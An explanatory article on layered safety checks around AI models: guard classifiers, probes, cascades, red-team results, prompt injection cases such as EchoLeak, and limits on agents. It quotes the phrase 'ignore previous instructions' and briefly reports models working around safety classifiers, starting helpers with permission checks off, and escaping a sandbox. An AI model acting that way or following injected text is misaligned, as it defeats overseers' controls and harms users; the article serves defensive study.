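# Layered safety checks and repair loops in AI pipelines

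## What layered checks and repair loops are

A layered safety pipeline is software around an AI model that runs several checks on a request, the model's answer and any action the model proposes, before anything reaches the user or the outside world. Developers use several checks because every check has a known error rate. A *layer* is any one check or restriction, such as a filter, a permission limit or a review by a person. Many pipelines form a *veto stack*, in which any single layer can block, so a harm gets through only if every layer misses it. Some also contain a *repair loop*, which returns a failed output to a model with feedback on the fault and then checks the revised version, up to a fixed number of rounds.

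### One request through the pipeline

An online shop might have a customer-service assistant that can answer questions and issue refunds. A customer writes that a £40 kettle arrived cracked and asks for a refund.

The message goes first to an input check. This can be a *rule layer*, a deterministic test that uses no model, such as a pattern match or an allowlist (a list of permitted values). The shop might use one to reject attachments of the wrong file type. The input check can also be a *guard classifier*, a separate model trained to label prompts, answers or whole exchanges as allowed or not. A complaint about a kettle should pass both.

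The message then goes to the main model, a large language model (LLM), along with the shop's standing instructions, the order record and the courier's delivery note. The model drafts a reply and proposes refunding £40 to the original card. Developers usually train the model to decline certain requests, and this training is a layer too. *From Alignment to Access Control* (2026), a framework for enforcing policies on generative AI, likens a hardened model to a doughnut. Better training and stern instructions can shrink the hole, but no method yet guarantees to close it, and the hardened model is still only one layer. While the model is working, the shop can also run a *probe*, a small classifier that reads the model's internal activations, which are the numbers the model computes as it produces each word.

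The output check examines the draft reply. For this check, the shop could use an *LLM judge*, a language model prompted to give a verdict on a text or a proposed action. If the draft promises the money within an hour but the shop's policy allows five working days, the judge fails the draft.

An action check deals with the refund itself. Simple rules can confirm that the order belongs to the logged-in customer, that the amount does not exceed the price paid, and that the shop has not already refunded the order. Beneath these rules, a permission limit prevents the assistant's account with the payment provider from sending more than £100, whatever the model writes. The pipeline releases the reply and the refund only after both have passed their checks.

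Running every check on every message takes time and money. A *cascade* saves some of both by running a cheap check on every message and a more expensive one only on those the first check flags as suspicious.

A *validator* decides whether an output passes or fails. It may be a guard classifier, an LLM judge, or simply a schema that specifies the fields and formats a refund instruction must have. When an output fails, the shop can respond in four ways. It can *block* the output and send the customer a refusal or a stock message. It can *escalate* the case to a member of staff, along with the reason for the failure. It can *repair* the draft by returning it to the model with a note that refunds take five working days, so that the model rewrites the sentence and the validator tests the new version. Or it can *regenerate*, discarding the draft and asking for a new one without giving feedback,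 in the hope that the mistake was due to chance. A wrong delivery date is clearly suited to repair. It is harder to choose a response to a £400 refund on a £40 kettle, because it might be a mistake or theft.

### Attacks and error rates

The US standards agency NIST (2025) defines a *jailbreak* as an attack by the system's own user "intended to circumvent restrictions placed on model outputs". For example, a customer might ask the assistant to play a manager with unlimited discretion, then ask this manager for £400.

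*Prompt injection* exploits the way applications join text from different sources into one prompt. The attacker supplies text that the model follows as if the developer had written it. In the indirect form, the attacker need never talk to the assistant, and instead plants the instruction in material it will read later, such as a delivery note stating that the order qualifies for a £400 goodwill credit. *A Lifecycle and Application-Stack Survey of Large Language Model Vulnerabilities* (Hashemi Natanzi and Tang, 2026) treats jailbreaking as a possible subclass or goal of prompt injection, which also covers data theft and tool misuse. For the shop, the practical difference between the two is where the hostile text comes in, because an input check that examines only the customer's messages will miss an instruction in the delivery note.

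In *Prompt injection is not SQL injection*, a blog post from the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, David C (2025) argues that filtering cannot fully solve this. A database can keep commands apart from data, but a language model only predicts the next token (a word or piece of a word) from all the text so far, and nothing inside it enforces a boundary between the shop's instructions and the courier's note. David C concludes that developers may never eliminate prompt injection, and prioritizes deterministic limits on what the system can do over keeping malicious text away from the model.

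The shop can measure how well its pipeline works by sending it test requests and counting the results. The counts below are invented for illustration.

| Test requests | Sent | Got past the input check | Obtained what they asked for |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful | 200 | 30 | 6 |
| Legitimate | 1,000 | 980 | 950 |

The *miss rate* of a check is the share of harmful cases that it lets through. For the input check, that is 30 out of 200, or 15%. The *attack success rate* is the share of harmful requests for which the attacker obtains a harmful result. Here it is 6 out of 200, or 3%, which is lower than the miss rate because the model declined some of the 30 and later layers stopped others. A *false refusal* is a legitimate request that the pipeline blocks or fails to answer. There were 50 in 1,000, or 5%. The input check caused 20 of these and the rest of the pipeline caused 30. False refusals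 accumulate in a veto stack because every layer that can block a request can also block a legitimate one.

These percentages have different denominators, and real traffic is very different from a test set in which one request in six is an attack. If the shop receives 100,000 requests and 100 of them are harmful, the same rates give 97 attacks stopped, 3 successful, and 4,995 honest customers turned away, roughly fifty for each attack stopped. The attack success rate is also measured per request, not per attacker, so someone who sends a hundred variants, each as good as those in the test, can expect about three to work.

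### From trenches to Swiss cheese

The idea of stacking imperfect defences is much older than AI. In the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Defense in Depth*, the agency's historian, Thomas Wellock, traces it to the First World War, when the French and German armies dug deep systems of connected trenches so that an enemy who broke the front line could still be stopped. The people responsible for safety at the wartime plutonium reactors in Hanford, Washington, borrowed the military language. Their "lines of defense" included trained operators, sealed fuel rods, shielding walls and backup cooling, and ended with a shutdown device that would have destroyed the reactor to save the operators' lives.

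The reasoning was in print by 1957, when the Atomic Energy Commission argued in a study of major reactor accidents that a destroyed core would endanger the public only if "two additional lines of defense were also breached" (quoted in NRC, 2016). The phrase "defense in depth" seems to date from 1958, again at Hanford. In 1965 the Commission's chairman, Glenn Seaborg, applied it to civilian reactors in a letter to Congress.

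Nuclear engineers later made the idea more exact. *Defence in Depth in Nuclear Safety* (1996), a report by an advisory group to the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), describes five levels of defence. At the first level, sound design and construction prevent abnormal operation. Control and surveillance systems catch it when it occurs, engineered safety features handle the accidents that the designers planned for, and accident management limits severe ones. At the fifth level, an off-site emergency response protects people if radioactive material escapes. Prevention has priority, and the later levels limit the harm when it fails. The group called the independence of the levels "a key element" and gave special attention to fires, floods and earthquakes, which can both start an accident and disable the means of coping with it. It also held that having several defences does not justify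 running a plant while one of them is missing. The shop would break this rule if it switched off a slow output check during a sale because the other checks were still on.

Information security's version of layered checks is *defense-in-depth*, which NIST's glossary describes as a strategy that combines people, technology and operations to set up barriers across multiple layers of an organisation.

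Most people now associate layered checks with an image from the psychologist James Reason. In *Human error*, Reason (2000) compared each defence to a slice of Swiss cheese whose holes keep opening, shutting and moving. A single hole rarely matters, but harm follows when the holes in many slices "momentarily line up". Reason attributed the holes to two causes. *Active failures* are slips and violations by people in direct contact with the system, and their effects are usually short-lived. *Latent conditions* come from earlier decisions by designers and managers, and can lie dormant for years. In the refund assistant, a latent condition might be a payment account with more permissions than it needs, or an outdated policy page that both the model and the judge use. Reason thought latent conditions were the better target because an organisation can find and fix them before anything goes wrong.

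The Swiss cheese model came directly from reactor safety. Larouzee and Le Coze (2020), in *Good and bad reasons*, trace an early version to a pub in 1987, where the nuclear engineer John Wreathall drew overlapping planes on a napkin and James Reason added the holes. Rob Lee suggested the Swiss cheese image a few years later. Larouzee and Le Coze also review criticisms that the model is simplistic and too general, but defend it as useful in high-risk industries.

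### The assumption about the holes

AI developers have adopted the picture along with some arithmetic. If layer *i* misses a harmful case with probability *mᵢ*, and the layers fail independently, then the chance that all *n* layers miss it is the product *m₁ × m₂ × … × mₙ*. Two such layers that each miss 10% of attacks would together miss 1%. *CivicShield* (2026), a seven-layer design for government chatbots, uses this product to argue that attacks become exponentially less likely to succeed with each layer. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) presents the product more cautiously, as a claim to compute and, where independence fails, to correct. It includes the complaint that "everyone recommends layers and nobody says what a layer is worth".

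How much protection layered checks add depends heavily on whether they fail independently. Dung and Mai (2025), in *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective*, imagine ten safety techniques that each fail with probability 0.1. The chance that all ten fail together is one in ten billion if the failures are independent, but one in ten if they are perfectly correlated, in which case nine of the techniques add nothing. Their paper covers methods for making AI systems safe in general, most of them applied during training, but the same arithmetic applies to filters. Their tentative finding that many of these safety methods share failure modes came from theoretical analysis.

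*CivicShield* relies on layers that are "independently-designed", which does not guarantee that they fail independently. Two teams can build guard classifiers separately and still train both mostly on English, so that a fraudulent request in another language gets past both. The *Swiss Cheese Model*, from the US Agency for Healthcare Research and Quality (AHRQ), gives a hospital example in which three separate checks against operating on the wrong side of a patient can all fail in the same emergency because everyone is in a hurry. It adds that such joint failures are distressingly common in health care.

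Reason's model fits deliberate attacks even less well. Perneger (2005) observed in *The Swiss cheese model of safety incidents* that the model draws attention to randomness "as opposed to deliberate action". Accidental failures pass through the holes by chance, but an *adaptive attacker* adjusts to the defences actually in place and will keep rewording a request until it finds a path through every slice. How far real layers fall short of the product has to be measured, as "Calculating what an added layer is worth" discusses.

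### Three meanings of "safer"

A developer who reports that layers made a product safer may mean that it produces fewer harmful outputs on ordinary traffic. These harms are accidents, such as the assistant refunding the wrong order or putting another customer's address in a reply. Because nobody is trying to cause them, a large sample of normal requests gives a fair estimate of how often they happen, and a repair loop that corrects mistakes in drafts can make them less frequent.

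The developer may instead mean fewer harmful outputs under attack, and evidence about accidents is of little use in judging that. A filter that blocks the phrase "ignore previous instructions" will catch clumsy attempts, but David C warns against relying on lists of blocked phrases, since attackers have endless ways to rephrase. An attack success rate is therefore informative only with a description of who attacked, what they knew about the defences and how many tries they had.

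The claim may instead be that a harmful output does less damage. Reason divided error management into making dangerous errors rarer and containing the ones that still occur. Containment matters more once a model can act. As Hashemi Natanzi and Tang point out, a jailbreak that yields only objectionable text in a plain chatbot can become a command to send, write or execute in a system with tools. Suppose each of the 6 successful attacks in the table won one fraudulent refund of £100, the most the shop's payment account can send at once. The shop would lose £600. If it lowered the limit to £50 and each attacker still got one payment, the loss would fall to £300, while the attack success rate would stay at 3%.

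## Arranging filters around a model

A developer who puts filters around a model has to decide what text each filter reads, how to combine the filters' verdicts, how high a suspicion score must be before the pipeline acts, and which checks to run while the model is still writing. Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, has published how it made these choices for a system called Constitutional Classifiers, along with the results of paying outsiders to break it. Both generations of the system, from 2025 and January 2026, consist of guard classifiers built only to block detailed help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) weapons, so they would not stop a fraudulent refund.

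### What each filter reads

A filter that reads only the prompt can stop a request before the model uses any computation on an answer, but it has to predict what the answer would be. A filter that reads only the answer evaluates the real output, but sometimes lacks the context it needs. For example, "Yes, the second one will work" is harmless in a conversation about kettle descalers but alarming in one about poisons. A filter that reads the whole exchange can use the prompt to interpret the answer.

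In *Constitutional Classifiers*, Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2025) placed one classifier on the prompt and another on the answer. Either could block an exchange, and the model itself already declined some requests. The classifiers are named after the *constitution* the team wrote to train them, a plain-language list of permitted kinds of content, such as explanations of high-school chemistry, and restricted kinds, such as how to acquire restricted chemicals. A language model generated prompts and answers of both kinds. The team varied these by translation, paraphrase and known styles of attack, then fine-tuned the classifiers on the results. To cover a new danger, a developer can edit the constitution and generate fresh training data.

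Sharma and colleagues tested two versions. They invited 405 people to attack the first, a prototype, in an exercise called *red-teaming*. They offered up to $15,000 for a *universal jailbreak*, a single strategy that works on most questions in a domain. In an estimated 3,000 or more hours, nobody got answers to all ten target questions with even half the detail that an unguarded model gave. But the prototype refused far more legitimate requests than later versions did. The second version was designed to use less computation and refuse fewer legitimate requests. In automated tests on attacks held out from training, it refused over 95% of them, against 14% for the model without classifiers. On real traffic, this version, which is not the one the red-teamers attacked, raised refusals by 0.38 percentage points. It added 23.7% to the computation needed to run the model.

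Anthropic's later testing found harmful exchanges in which neither the prompt nor the answer looked harmful alone. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) therefore replaced both filters with one *exchange classifier*, which reads the prompt first, then checks each new batch of the answer in the context of everything before it. This needed no special training method, because the existing prompt classifier worked well when it was given the answer too. The exchange classifier used about 50% more compute than the pair it replaced, since a larger model now had to read the answers. Red-teamers found serious vulnerabilities in it about half as often per attempt. Going from two filters to one seems to have made the system harder to break, so the number of filters in a pipeline is a poor guide to its strength.

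### Veto stacks and cascades

A veto stack accumulates false refusals, whereas a cascade, which blocks a case only if both checks object, accumulates misses.

Suppose a cheap check flags 95% of harmful exchanges and 10% of legitimate ones, while a costly check flags 90% and 1%. If the two make their mistakes independently, these invented figures give:

| Arrangement | Harmful exchanges blocked | Legitimate exchanges blocked |
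|---|---|---|
| Costly check alone | 90% | 1% |
| Veto stack of both | 99.5% | 10.9% |
| Cascade, cheap check first | 85.5% | 0.1% |

A public product can't turn away one honest customer in nine, so the veto stack would need a much higher flagging threshold on the lightweight check, and would then catch fewer attacks. The cascade misses more attacks than the compute-intensive check does alone, because any attack that gets past the first stage never reaches the second. A developer can recover some of that loss by lowering the second check's flagging threshold, which is tolerable when so few legitimate exchanges get that far.

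The thresholds in a cascade serve different purposes. Cunningham and colleagues set the first low enough to flag the vast majority of attacks from earlier red-teaming. They accepted many false alarms because an alarm at this stage only sends the exchange to a better classifier. They set the second threshold so that the second classifier, used alone, would flag 0.1% of conversations in WildChat, a public collection of real chatbot use. They also fixed the refusal rate when comparing classifiers elsewhere in the work. Otherwise, a filter can look more accurate simply because its threshold makes it refuse more.

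The first-stage classifier was about a third of the size and cost of the second, and passed on roughly 10% of traffic. If running the second classifier on all traffic would cost £1, the cascade costs about 33p for the first stage and 10p for the second, so the first stage accounts for about 77% of the cost. The whole system was 5.4 times cheaper than the single exchange classifier. Most of that saving came from a more efficient second-stage model, which gave a threefold saving on its own.

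OpenAI, the developer of ChatGPT, also uses a first tier that takes little compute. Cunningham and colleagues describe its 2025 safeguards, in which a fast classifier checks only whether content is about a sensitive subject such as biology, and a second classifier that takes more compute examines the content that is. Anthropic's first stage instead looks for attempts to get around the safeguards. Detecting a topic is easier, but on a service popular with biology students, a topic filter would send many homework questions to the second tier.

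### Checks that run while the model writes

Chat products usually show an answer word by word as the model produces it. A filter that waits for the finished answer must either delay the display or judge the text after the user has read it. The 2025 output classifier avoided this by estimating, at every token, how likely the *complete* answer was to be harmful. Once the estimate crossed a threshold, the pipeline stopped the answer. It could not take back what the user had already seen, so it had to stop quickly. One red-teamer appeared to have found a universal jailbreak in the 2025 prototype, but Sharma and colleagues traced the result to a programming error in the software around the classifier, which let through up to 128 more tokens after the classifier had flagged the answer.

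Running a second language model alongside the first for every token is expensive. A probe is far cheaper because it reuses numbers that the main model has already computed. Cunningham and colleagues used a *linear* probe, which multiplies each activation by a learned weight and adds up the results:

*zₜ = w · aₜ + b*

Here *aₜ* is the list of activations at token *t* from every depth of the network, and *w* and *b* are values learned in training. The score *zₜ* is a *logit*, a number that converts to a probability. A logit of 0 corresponds to 50%, 2 to about 88%, and −3 to about 5%. For a mid-sized open model, such a probe needs an estimated 377,000 arithmetic operations per token, while a small separate classifier would need about 8 billion, some 21,000 times as many.

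Raw scores of this kind fluctuate from token to token, and a single odd token could end a harmless answer. During training, the team averaged the scores over a sliding window of 16 tokens so that the probe had to detect harm consistently over a stretch of text. In operation, they used an exponential moving average, which blends each new score into a running average and gradually reduces the weight of older scores. This has much the same effect, but the system only has to store one number between tokens.

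Training was also difficult, in a subtler way, because each label covered an entire exchange, while the probe had to classify the exchange at every point. A harmful answer can open with a harmless paragraph, and ordinary training would penalise the probe for scoring that paragraph as harmless. The team therefore weighted each position by the exponential of its smoothed score. Positions that the probe scored as harmless then counted for almost nothing, so it was barely penalised for passing a harmless opening. A confident alarm in a harmless exchange counted heavily, which was appropriate because a single alarm cuts off the answer.

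The team tested the probe on about 7,000 recorded exchanges from red-teamers whose work was not used in training. With every classifier set to refuse 0.1% of WildChat, the attack success rate against the probe was about 1.4%. The probe beat the smaller of the two external classifiers and nearly matched the larger, although it raised more false alarms on legitimate scientific questions. The test replayed old attacks, so no attacker was adapting to the probe.

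### Combining the scores

The probe and the external classifier learned from the same kind of data, yet their scores on the recorded attacks were less closely correlated than those of the two external classifiers, plausibly because the probe reads the main model's internal state while the others read text. The lower correlation makes the probe more useful to combine with an external classifier, and "Calculating what an added layer is worth" gives the formula. Averaging the probe's logit with that of the larger external classifier gave a lower attack success rate than either alone, and did better than averaging the two external classifiers. The team chose the weights for each pair on the same test set they used to report the result, which somewhat overstates how well the combinations work. For the probe and the larger classifier, equal weights did nearly as well, so the overstatement is probably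 small.

The final system puts these parts in sequence:

1. The probe scores every exchange while the model is writing.
2. If the smoothed score stays below a threshold, nothing else happens and the answer continues.
3. If it crosses the threshold, an external exchange classifier, fine-tuned from the small model Claude Haiku 4.5, scores the exchange too.
4. The system computes a final score, *z = 0.55 × z(probe) + 0.45 × z(classifier)*, and refuses if the result is too high.

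If the probe gives an exchange a logit of 2 and the classifier gives it −3, the final score is 1.10 − 1.35 = −0.25, or about 44%. With a refusal threshold of 50%, the exchange would pass. If the probe's logit were 4, the final score would be 0.85, or about 70%, and the system would refuse even though the classifier's score was very low. The decision at the second stage therefore always depends on both components. The weighted sum also preserves each component's confidence, which a pair of yes-or-no votes would discard.

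Anthropic ran this system on real traffic to Claude Sonnet 4.5 throughout December 2025 as a *shadow deployment*, recording its verdicts without acting on them. The probe sent about 5.5% of traffic to the second stage, and the system flagged 0.05% of all traffic, or 500 exchanges per million. Some of these were presumably real attempts at misuse, so the filter would have wrongly refused at most 0.05% of exchanges.

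### How far the red-team results go

Cunningham and colleagues had human red-teamers attack four systems. They counted a *high-risk vulnerability* whenever a single attack got a system to answer more than five of eight target questions with at least half as much detail as an unguarded model.

| System | Model guarded | Attempts | High-risk vulnerabilities | Per 1,000 attempts | Computation (last generation = 100) | Refusals on real traffic |
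|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Last generation: separate prompt and answer classifiers | Claude Sonnet 3.7 | 695,000 | 13 | 0.0187 | 100 | 0.073% |
| Single exchange classifier | Claude Opus 4 | 226,000 | 2 | 0.0089 | 150 | 0.038% |
| Two-stage cascade | Claude Opus 4 | 569,000 | 5 | 0.0088 | 27.8 | 0.036% |
| Final system with probe | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 198,000 | 1 | 0.0051 | 3.5 | 0.050% |

Red-teamers spent an estimated 1,736 hours on the final system. They found one high-risk attack, which took 30 hours to develop. No attack got the system to answer all eight questions at the required level of detail.

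The counts are too small to make the ranking clear. If the final system had been exactly as easy to break as the last generation, 198,000 attempts would have produced 3.7 vulnerabilities on average, with about a 12% chance of producing one or none. A 95% confidence interval for its true rate runs from roughly 0.0001 to 0.028 per thousand, which includes the last generation's 0.0187. This interval is too narrow because it treats attempts as independent, when one person may make hundreds of attempts to refine a single idea.

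The three newer systems all read whole exchanges. Pooled, they had 8 vulnerabilities in 993,000 attempts, less than half the old rate. A difference that large in their favour would arise by chance only about 4% or 5% of the time. The evidence that reading prompt and answer together helps is therefore somewhat stronger than the evidence that the final system is better than the two before it.

The guarded models also differed, which Cunningham and colleagues think matters little because the earlier work found that robustness depended mainly on the classifiers. Before testing the cascade, they also raised the top reward to $35,000, replaced four of the eight questions, showed participants sample questions with the marking scheme, and stopped counting attempts against a fixed allowance. Better guidance should have helped the attackers, but the last change may have encouraged careless attempts,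 which lower the rate of vulnerabilities per attempt without making the defence any better.

A bounty programme can miss a universal jailbreak. No participant found one for the cascade, but experts outside the programme did, with substantial effort and automated tools. The absence of a universal jailbreak in the final system's 1,736 hours of testing therefore does not show that none exists.

The efficiency gains are better supported, since they do not depend on counting rare events. The final system needed 3.5% of the last generation's extra computation. If that extra was close to the 23.7% measured in 2025, the new filters add less than 1% to the computation needed to run the model. The final system's refusal rate was 0.05%, about a third lower than the 0.073% for Cunningham and colleagues' own version of the older design, but slightly higher than the rates for the two intermediate systems.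 Cunningham and colleagues contrast the 0.05% with the 0.38% that Sharma and colleagues reported, which makes the improvement look larger.

### Thresholds with a safety margin

CBRN weapons are a relatively easy subject to filter because few people have a legitimate need for detailed instructions. Cybersecurity is harder because attackers and defenders may make the same request. By 2026 Anthropic had a model it considered too capable in cybersecurity to release without further restrictions. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) describes how the company split the model into two products in June. Claude Fable 5 went on general release with new classifiers for cybersecurity, biology and chemistry, frontier AI development, and attempts to copy the model's abilities into another model. Claude Mythos 5, which has the same weights but fewer safeguards, went to a small group of vetted partners.

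A follow-up post by Anthropic sorts cybersecurity requests into four categories. The classifiers are meant to block *prohibited* uses, such as writing ransomware, and *high-risk dual use*, such as breaking into a system to test its defences, which security professionals do every day. *Low-risk dual use* includes scanning publicly accessible systems, and *benign* use includes debugging and reading logs. The company would rather allow most requests in the last two categories, but it sets the threshold so that the classifiers block a large fraction of the low-risk requests and some benign ones.

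Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) describes a "safety margin" of probably harmless requests that a classifier blocks as a precaution, and gives two reasons for it. A classifier that blocks these requests is less likely to miss a harmful one that resembles them. The margin also limits the harm from small breaches, since an attacker who gets slightly past the classifier reaches only the material that was blocked as a precaution.

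The second reason was tested three days after the launch, when the US government put export controls on both models. It had learned that researchers at Amazon had got Fable 5 to identify software vulnerabilities and, in one case, to demonstrate how to exploit one. Anthropic suspended access for everyone. It found that several weaker models could identify the same vulnerabilities, and concluded that the bypass had reached only into the margin. It still trained another classifier, which blocked the reported technique in over 99% of cases but also flagged more harmless coding and debugging requests. The 99% figure applies only to that technique and doesn't measure the miss rate against new ones.

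A wide margin need not mean a permanently high rate of false refusals. Moving a threshold trades misses against false refusals, but improving the classifier can reduce both. Anthropic widened the margin again for Fable 5.1, released in September, because the model was more capable, yet it reported fewer false positives than Fable 5 had at launch. For biology, Anthropic explained in August, it started with a very broad classifier to avoid delaying the release, then spent several weeks rewriting the constitution to exempt harmless uses.

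Filters can lower a model's benchmark scores. *The Cage Is in the Table Now* (paddo, 2026) compares the two versions of the 5.1 model on Terminal-Bench, which tests command-line work. Fable scored 5.1 points lower than Mythos because the cybersecurity safeguards intervened on tasks unrelated to cybersecurity. On a related test of scientific work, the current 5.2 versions are 0.7 points apart, at 74.6% and 75.3%.

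### Falling back to a weaker model

Anthropic's *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Fable models* explains that when a request to Fable is blocked, the app usually sends it to a less capable Claude model and tells the user about the switch. Requests about biology, chemistry or frontier AI development go to Claude Opus 5, and those about offensive cybersecurity go to the older Opus 4.8. Neither model answers attempts to extract Fable's hidden reasoning. Outside developers who build on Fable have to set up this fallback themselves.

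This softens the effect of a false refusal, since a student with a harmless question about viruses still gets an answer. It also limits what an attacker gains from triggering the filter. In Anthropic's June tests, Fable 5 did about as well on cybersecurity tasks as Opus 4.8, because Opus 4.8 was in effect doing them. But the fallback model becomes part of the attack surface. According to paddo, every successful attack in Anthropic's tests of Fable 5.1 ran on the fallback model. The attackers didn't gain access to the stronger model's abilities, but they still obtained something, so the arrangement is only as safe as the weaker model and its filters.

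Fable's classifiers review everything the model reads, including files, search results and stored memories. A document the user has never opened can therefore trigger a block. This catches material that a filter on the customer's messages alone would miss, but it also gives honest users some puzzling refusals. Anthropic also charges for certain requests that it blocks before the model has written anything, to disrupt coordinated attacks. It does this in the categories where its false positive rates are lowest.

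### Account access as a layer

A filter that reads only text cannot make some decisions. A hired security team and a criminal may use exactly the same words in a request to test a hospital network's defences. According to Anthropic's post on the four categories, the legitimate case depends on "who is doing the work, and under what authorization". A pipeline can use that information only if it comes from a source outside the conversation.

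Anthropic uses a customer's account to determine which safeguards apply to a model. *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (Anthropic, 2026) confirms that the two products released in November are still one underlying model. Anyone can use Fable 5.2. Organisations in cybersecurity or biomedical research can apply for Mythos 5.2 through a verification programme for their field, and pay the same price per token. According to Mowshowitz's *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (2026), the only difference is that Mythos has more permissive safeguards, mainly in those two fields. The cybersecurity programme also covers advanced capabilities on less powerful models, such as Claude Opus 5.5.

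Access tiers let a developer set different thresholds for different people. With a single threshold, the developer would have to either block hired security teams or help criminals. Vetting lets the developer keep cautious filters on the public version without blocking approved professionals. But vetting happens when an organisation applies, and misuse can happen later, through a stolen password or a dishonest employee. Because vetted users have looser filters, the developer relies more on monitoring to catch such misuse. According to Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2*, customers must by default let the company keep their data for 30 days so that it can look for misuse. Some organisations with confidential records will find this hard to accept. The company plans an alternative that would run the automated monitoring on data held in the customer's own systems.

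## Limiting what an agent can do when a filter fails

An *agent* is a model that can act through tools, for example by reading files, sending messages, running code or paying refunds. An attack that gets past its filters can therefore lose money or expose private records. TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* (2026) reports that the GPT-5.6 models resisted injections typed into the chat better than those that arrived through tools and external content. According to The Decoder, OpenAI conceded in December 2025, as David C had, that prompt injection may never be fully solved.

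Developers therefore need some layers that still work when the pipeline has failed to recognise an attack. Operating systems already work this way. *Ring-0 by Default* (2026) points out that an operating system assumes a running program may be hostile, while agent software treats the model as a cooperative component. That trust can be misplaced even without an attacker. Anthropic's internal monitoring caught rare cases of Claude Mythos 5.1 working around safety classifiers, and very rare ones in which it started helper agents with their permission checks switched off. These cases made up less than 0.01% of monitored completions, and the model was trying to finish the user's task.

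### Permissions, limits and approvals

*Least privilege* means giving a component only the permissions its task requires. Aalto University's *Defending LLM Systems*, a set of teaching notes, suggests applying it by creating a separate database account for each tool. The shop's assistant could then read the logged-in customer's orders but not the whole customer table, so no injected instruction could make it leak the table. Least privilege does not prevent misuse of the permissions the assistant does need, so an assistant that can pay refunds could still pay the wrong one.

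Permissions also need something to enforce them. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* (2026) adds the principle of *complete mediation*, under which a checkpoint outside the model validates every request against the policy. People can still write a policy that is too permissive or a checkpoint with a bug that lets a request through unchecked.

A *typed* tool call has named fields in fixed formats, such as an order number and an amount. These fields let the shop's simple rules check a refund against the order record and reject £400 for a £40 kettle. The rules cannot establish whether the kettle was really cracked. The method also depends on each tool having a clear meaning. For agents that operate a computer through its screen, Foerster, Blanchard and colleagues (2026) note in *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too* that a click at given coordinates might log in, delete data or open a malicious site,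 depending on what is on the screen.

A list of allowed destinations restricts where money or data can go. If refunds can only go to the original card, an attacker cannot send them to another account. The list fails if the attacker can collect from a permitted destination, or if a permitted service forwards what it receives.

A more precise version sets the allowed destinations separately for each piece of data. *An AI Agent Execution Environment to Safeguard User Data* (Stanley, Verma and colleagues, 2026) describes a system called GAAP that does this. For example, GAAP might let an airline receive a passport number but stop the agent from emailing it to a friend. It also logs what the airline has received, so it treats a later booking confirmation as possibly containing the passport number. GAAP blocked every data-disclosure attack in the paper's tests and lowered task success by at most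 10%. But it protects only confidentiality, so an attacker could still trick the agent into booking the wrong flight.

*Sandboxed execution* runs code in an isolated environment with restricted access to files and networks. OpenAI's *ChatGPT Agent System Card* (2025), for example, describes a terminal with limited network access. A sandbox confines the damage from malicious code to whatever is inside it, but that may include the user's most important files. Sandboxes can also have vulnerabilities. During external testing of Anthropic's 5.1 model, a partner saw the model exploit one to read files outside its environment. Anthropic rated the incident as low severity.

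Spending limits accept that some attacks will succeed and cap what they cost. Suppose fraudsters make 200 attempts to get refunds on £400 coffee machines, so that the rule comparing the refund with the price doesn't help. The model falls for 10% of the attempts that reach it, and the filter misses one attempt in five. With a cap of £100 per payment, these invented figures give the following expected losses:

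| Arrangement | Attacks of a familiar kind | New wording that the filter always misses |
|---|---|---|
| No filter, no cap | £8,000 | £8,000 |
| Filter only | £1,600 | £8,000 |
| Cap only | £2,000 | £2,000 |
| Filter and cap | £400 | £2,000 |

The filter makes bad refunds less likely, and the cap reduces how much each one costs. Against familiar attacks, the filter alone does better than the cap alone, but only the cap still helps once the fraudsters find new wording. A cap per payment doesn't limit the total loss, since 2,000 attempts would cost ten times as much as 200. If the shop normally refunds £2,000 a day and adds a daily limit of £3,000, no attack can take more than £3,000 in a day. But an attacker who uses up the allowance will make honest customers wait until the next day for their refunds.

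The same reasoning applies to deletions, so the shop could let the assistant delete at most ten records an hour and keep each deleted record recoverable for a month. Training a model to be careful is no substitute for these limits. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) describes a test in which the model must finish a task without overwriting the user's changes. The largest model, Sol, scored 0.83 for avoiding overwrites, slightly below its predecessor's 0.88, and 0.44 for avoiding them while also completing the task correctly.

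Human approval suits steps that nobody can undo, and a person can notice things that no rule anticipates. OpenAI trains its models to ask before risky actions on a computer, and Sol scored 0.98 for financial transactions and 0.93 for general confirmations. Even with these high scores, the approval step still depends on the model's judgement. If the shop's payment software triggers the request instead, the assistant cannot skip it. Approval will still fail if the reviewer sees only a summary written by the model that the attacker has fooled.

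### EchoLeak

In January 2025, researchers at Aim Labs found that an outsider could steal confidential data from Microsoft 365 Copilot, an assistant that reads a user's emails and files, by sending the user a single email. The user did not have to click on anything. Reddy and Gujral (2025), in *EchoLeak*, show that the attack got past three protections:

- An input classifier looked for prompt injections, but the email read like ordinary business correspondence.
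- An output filter removed external links from Copilot's answers, but did not recognise every way of writing a link.
- An allowlist restricted the sites from which the app could load content, but one permitted Microsoft service would fetch material from other addresses.

Copilot had also placed the outsider's email in the same context as the company's internal documents, which Reddy and Gujral consider a violation of least privilege.

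The three protections worked in different ways, but multiplying their miss rates would have given a poor estimate of how often all three would fail together, because the researchers could study each one separately and look for a gap in it.

Microsoft fixed the flaw on its own servers in May, before Aim Labs published the details in June, and said it had no evidence that anyone had exploited it. Reddy and Gujral add that Copilot now strips the missed type of link, along with embedded images, from incoming external content. Microsoft also reportedly introduced options to keep external communications out of Copilot in certain contexts. This blocks unknown attacks by the same route as well as the known one that stripping prevents, although Copilot then may not use messages the user needs.

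### Keeping instructions apart from data

An agent that ignored all outside material would be of little use to a shop that has to read delivery notes. CaMeL, a design from Google DeepMind (2025), lets an agent use such material without taking instructions from it. It builds on Simon Willison's 2023 proposal to divide the work between two language models, one of which never sees untrusted text. Nikolaou, Eckhoff and colleagues (2026), in *CaMeLoT*, describe the mechanism in detail. If a member of the shop's staff asked a CaMeL agent to refund an order provided that the courier confirms the damage, it would work like this:

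1. A *privileged* model reads the request but not the delivery note. It writes a short program that fetches the order and the note, finds out whether the note reports damage and, if so, refunds the price paid.
2. An interpreter, which is ordinary software, runs the program and calls the tools.
3. A *quarantined* model, which has no tools, reads the note and returns a value such as "damaged: yes".
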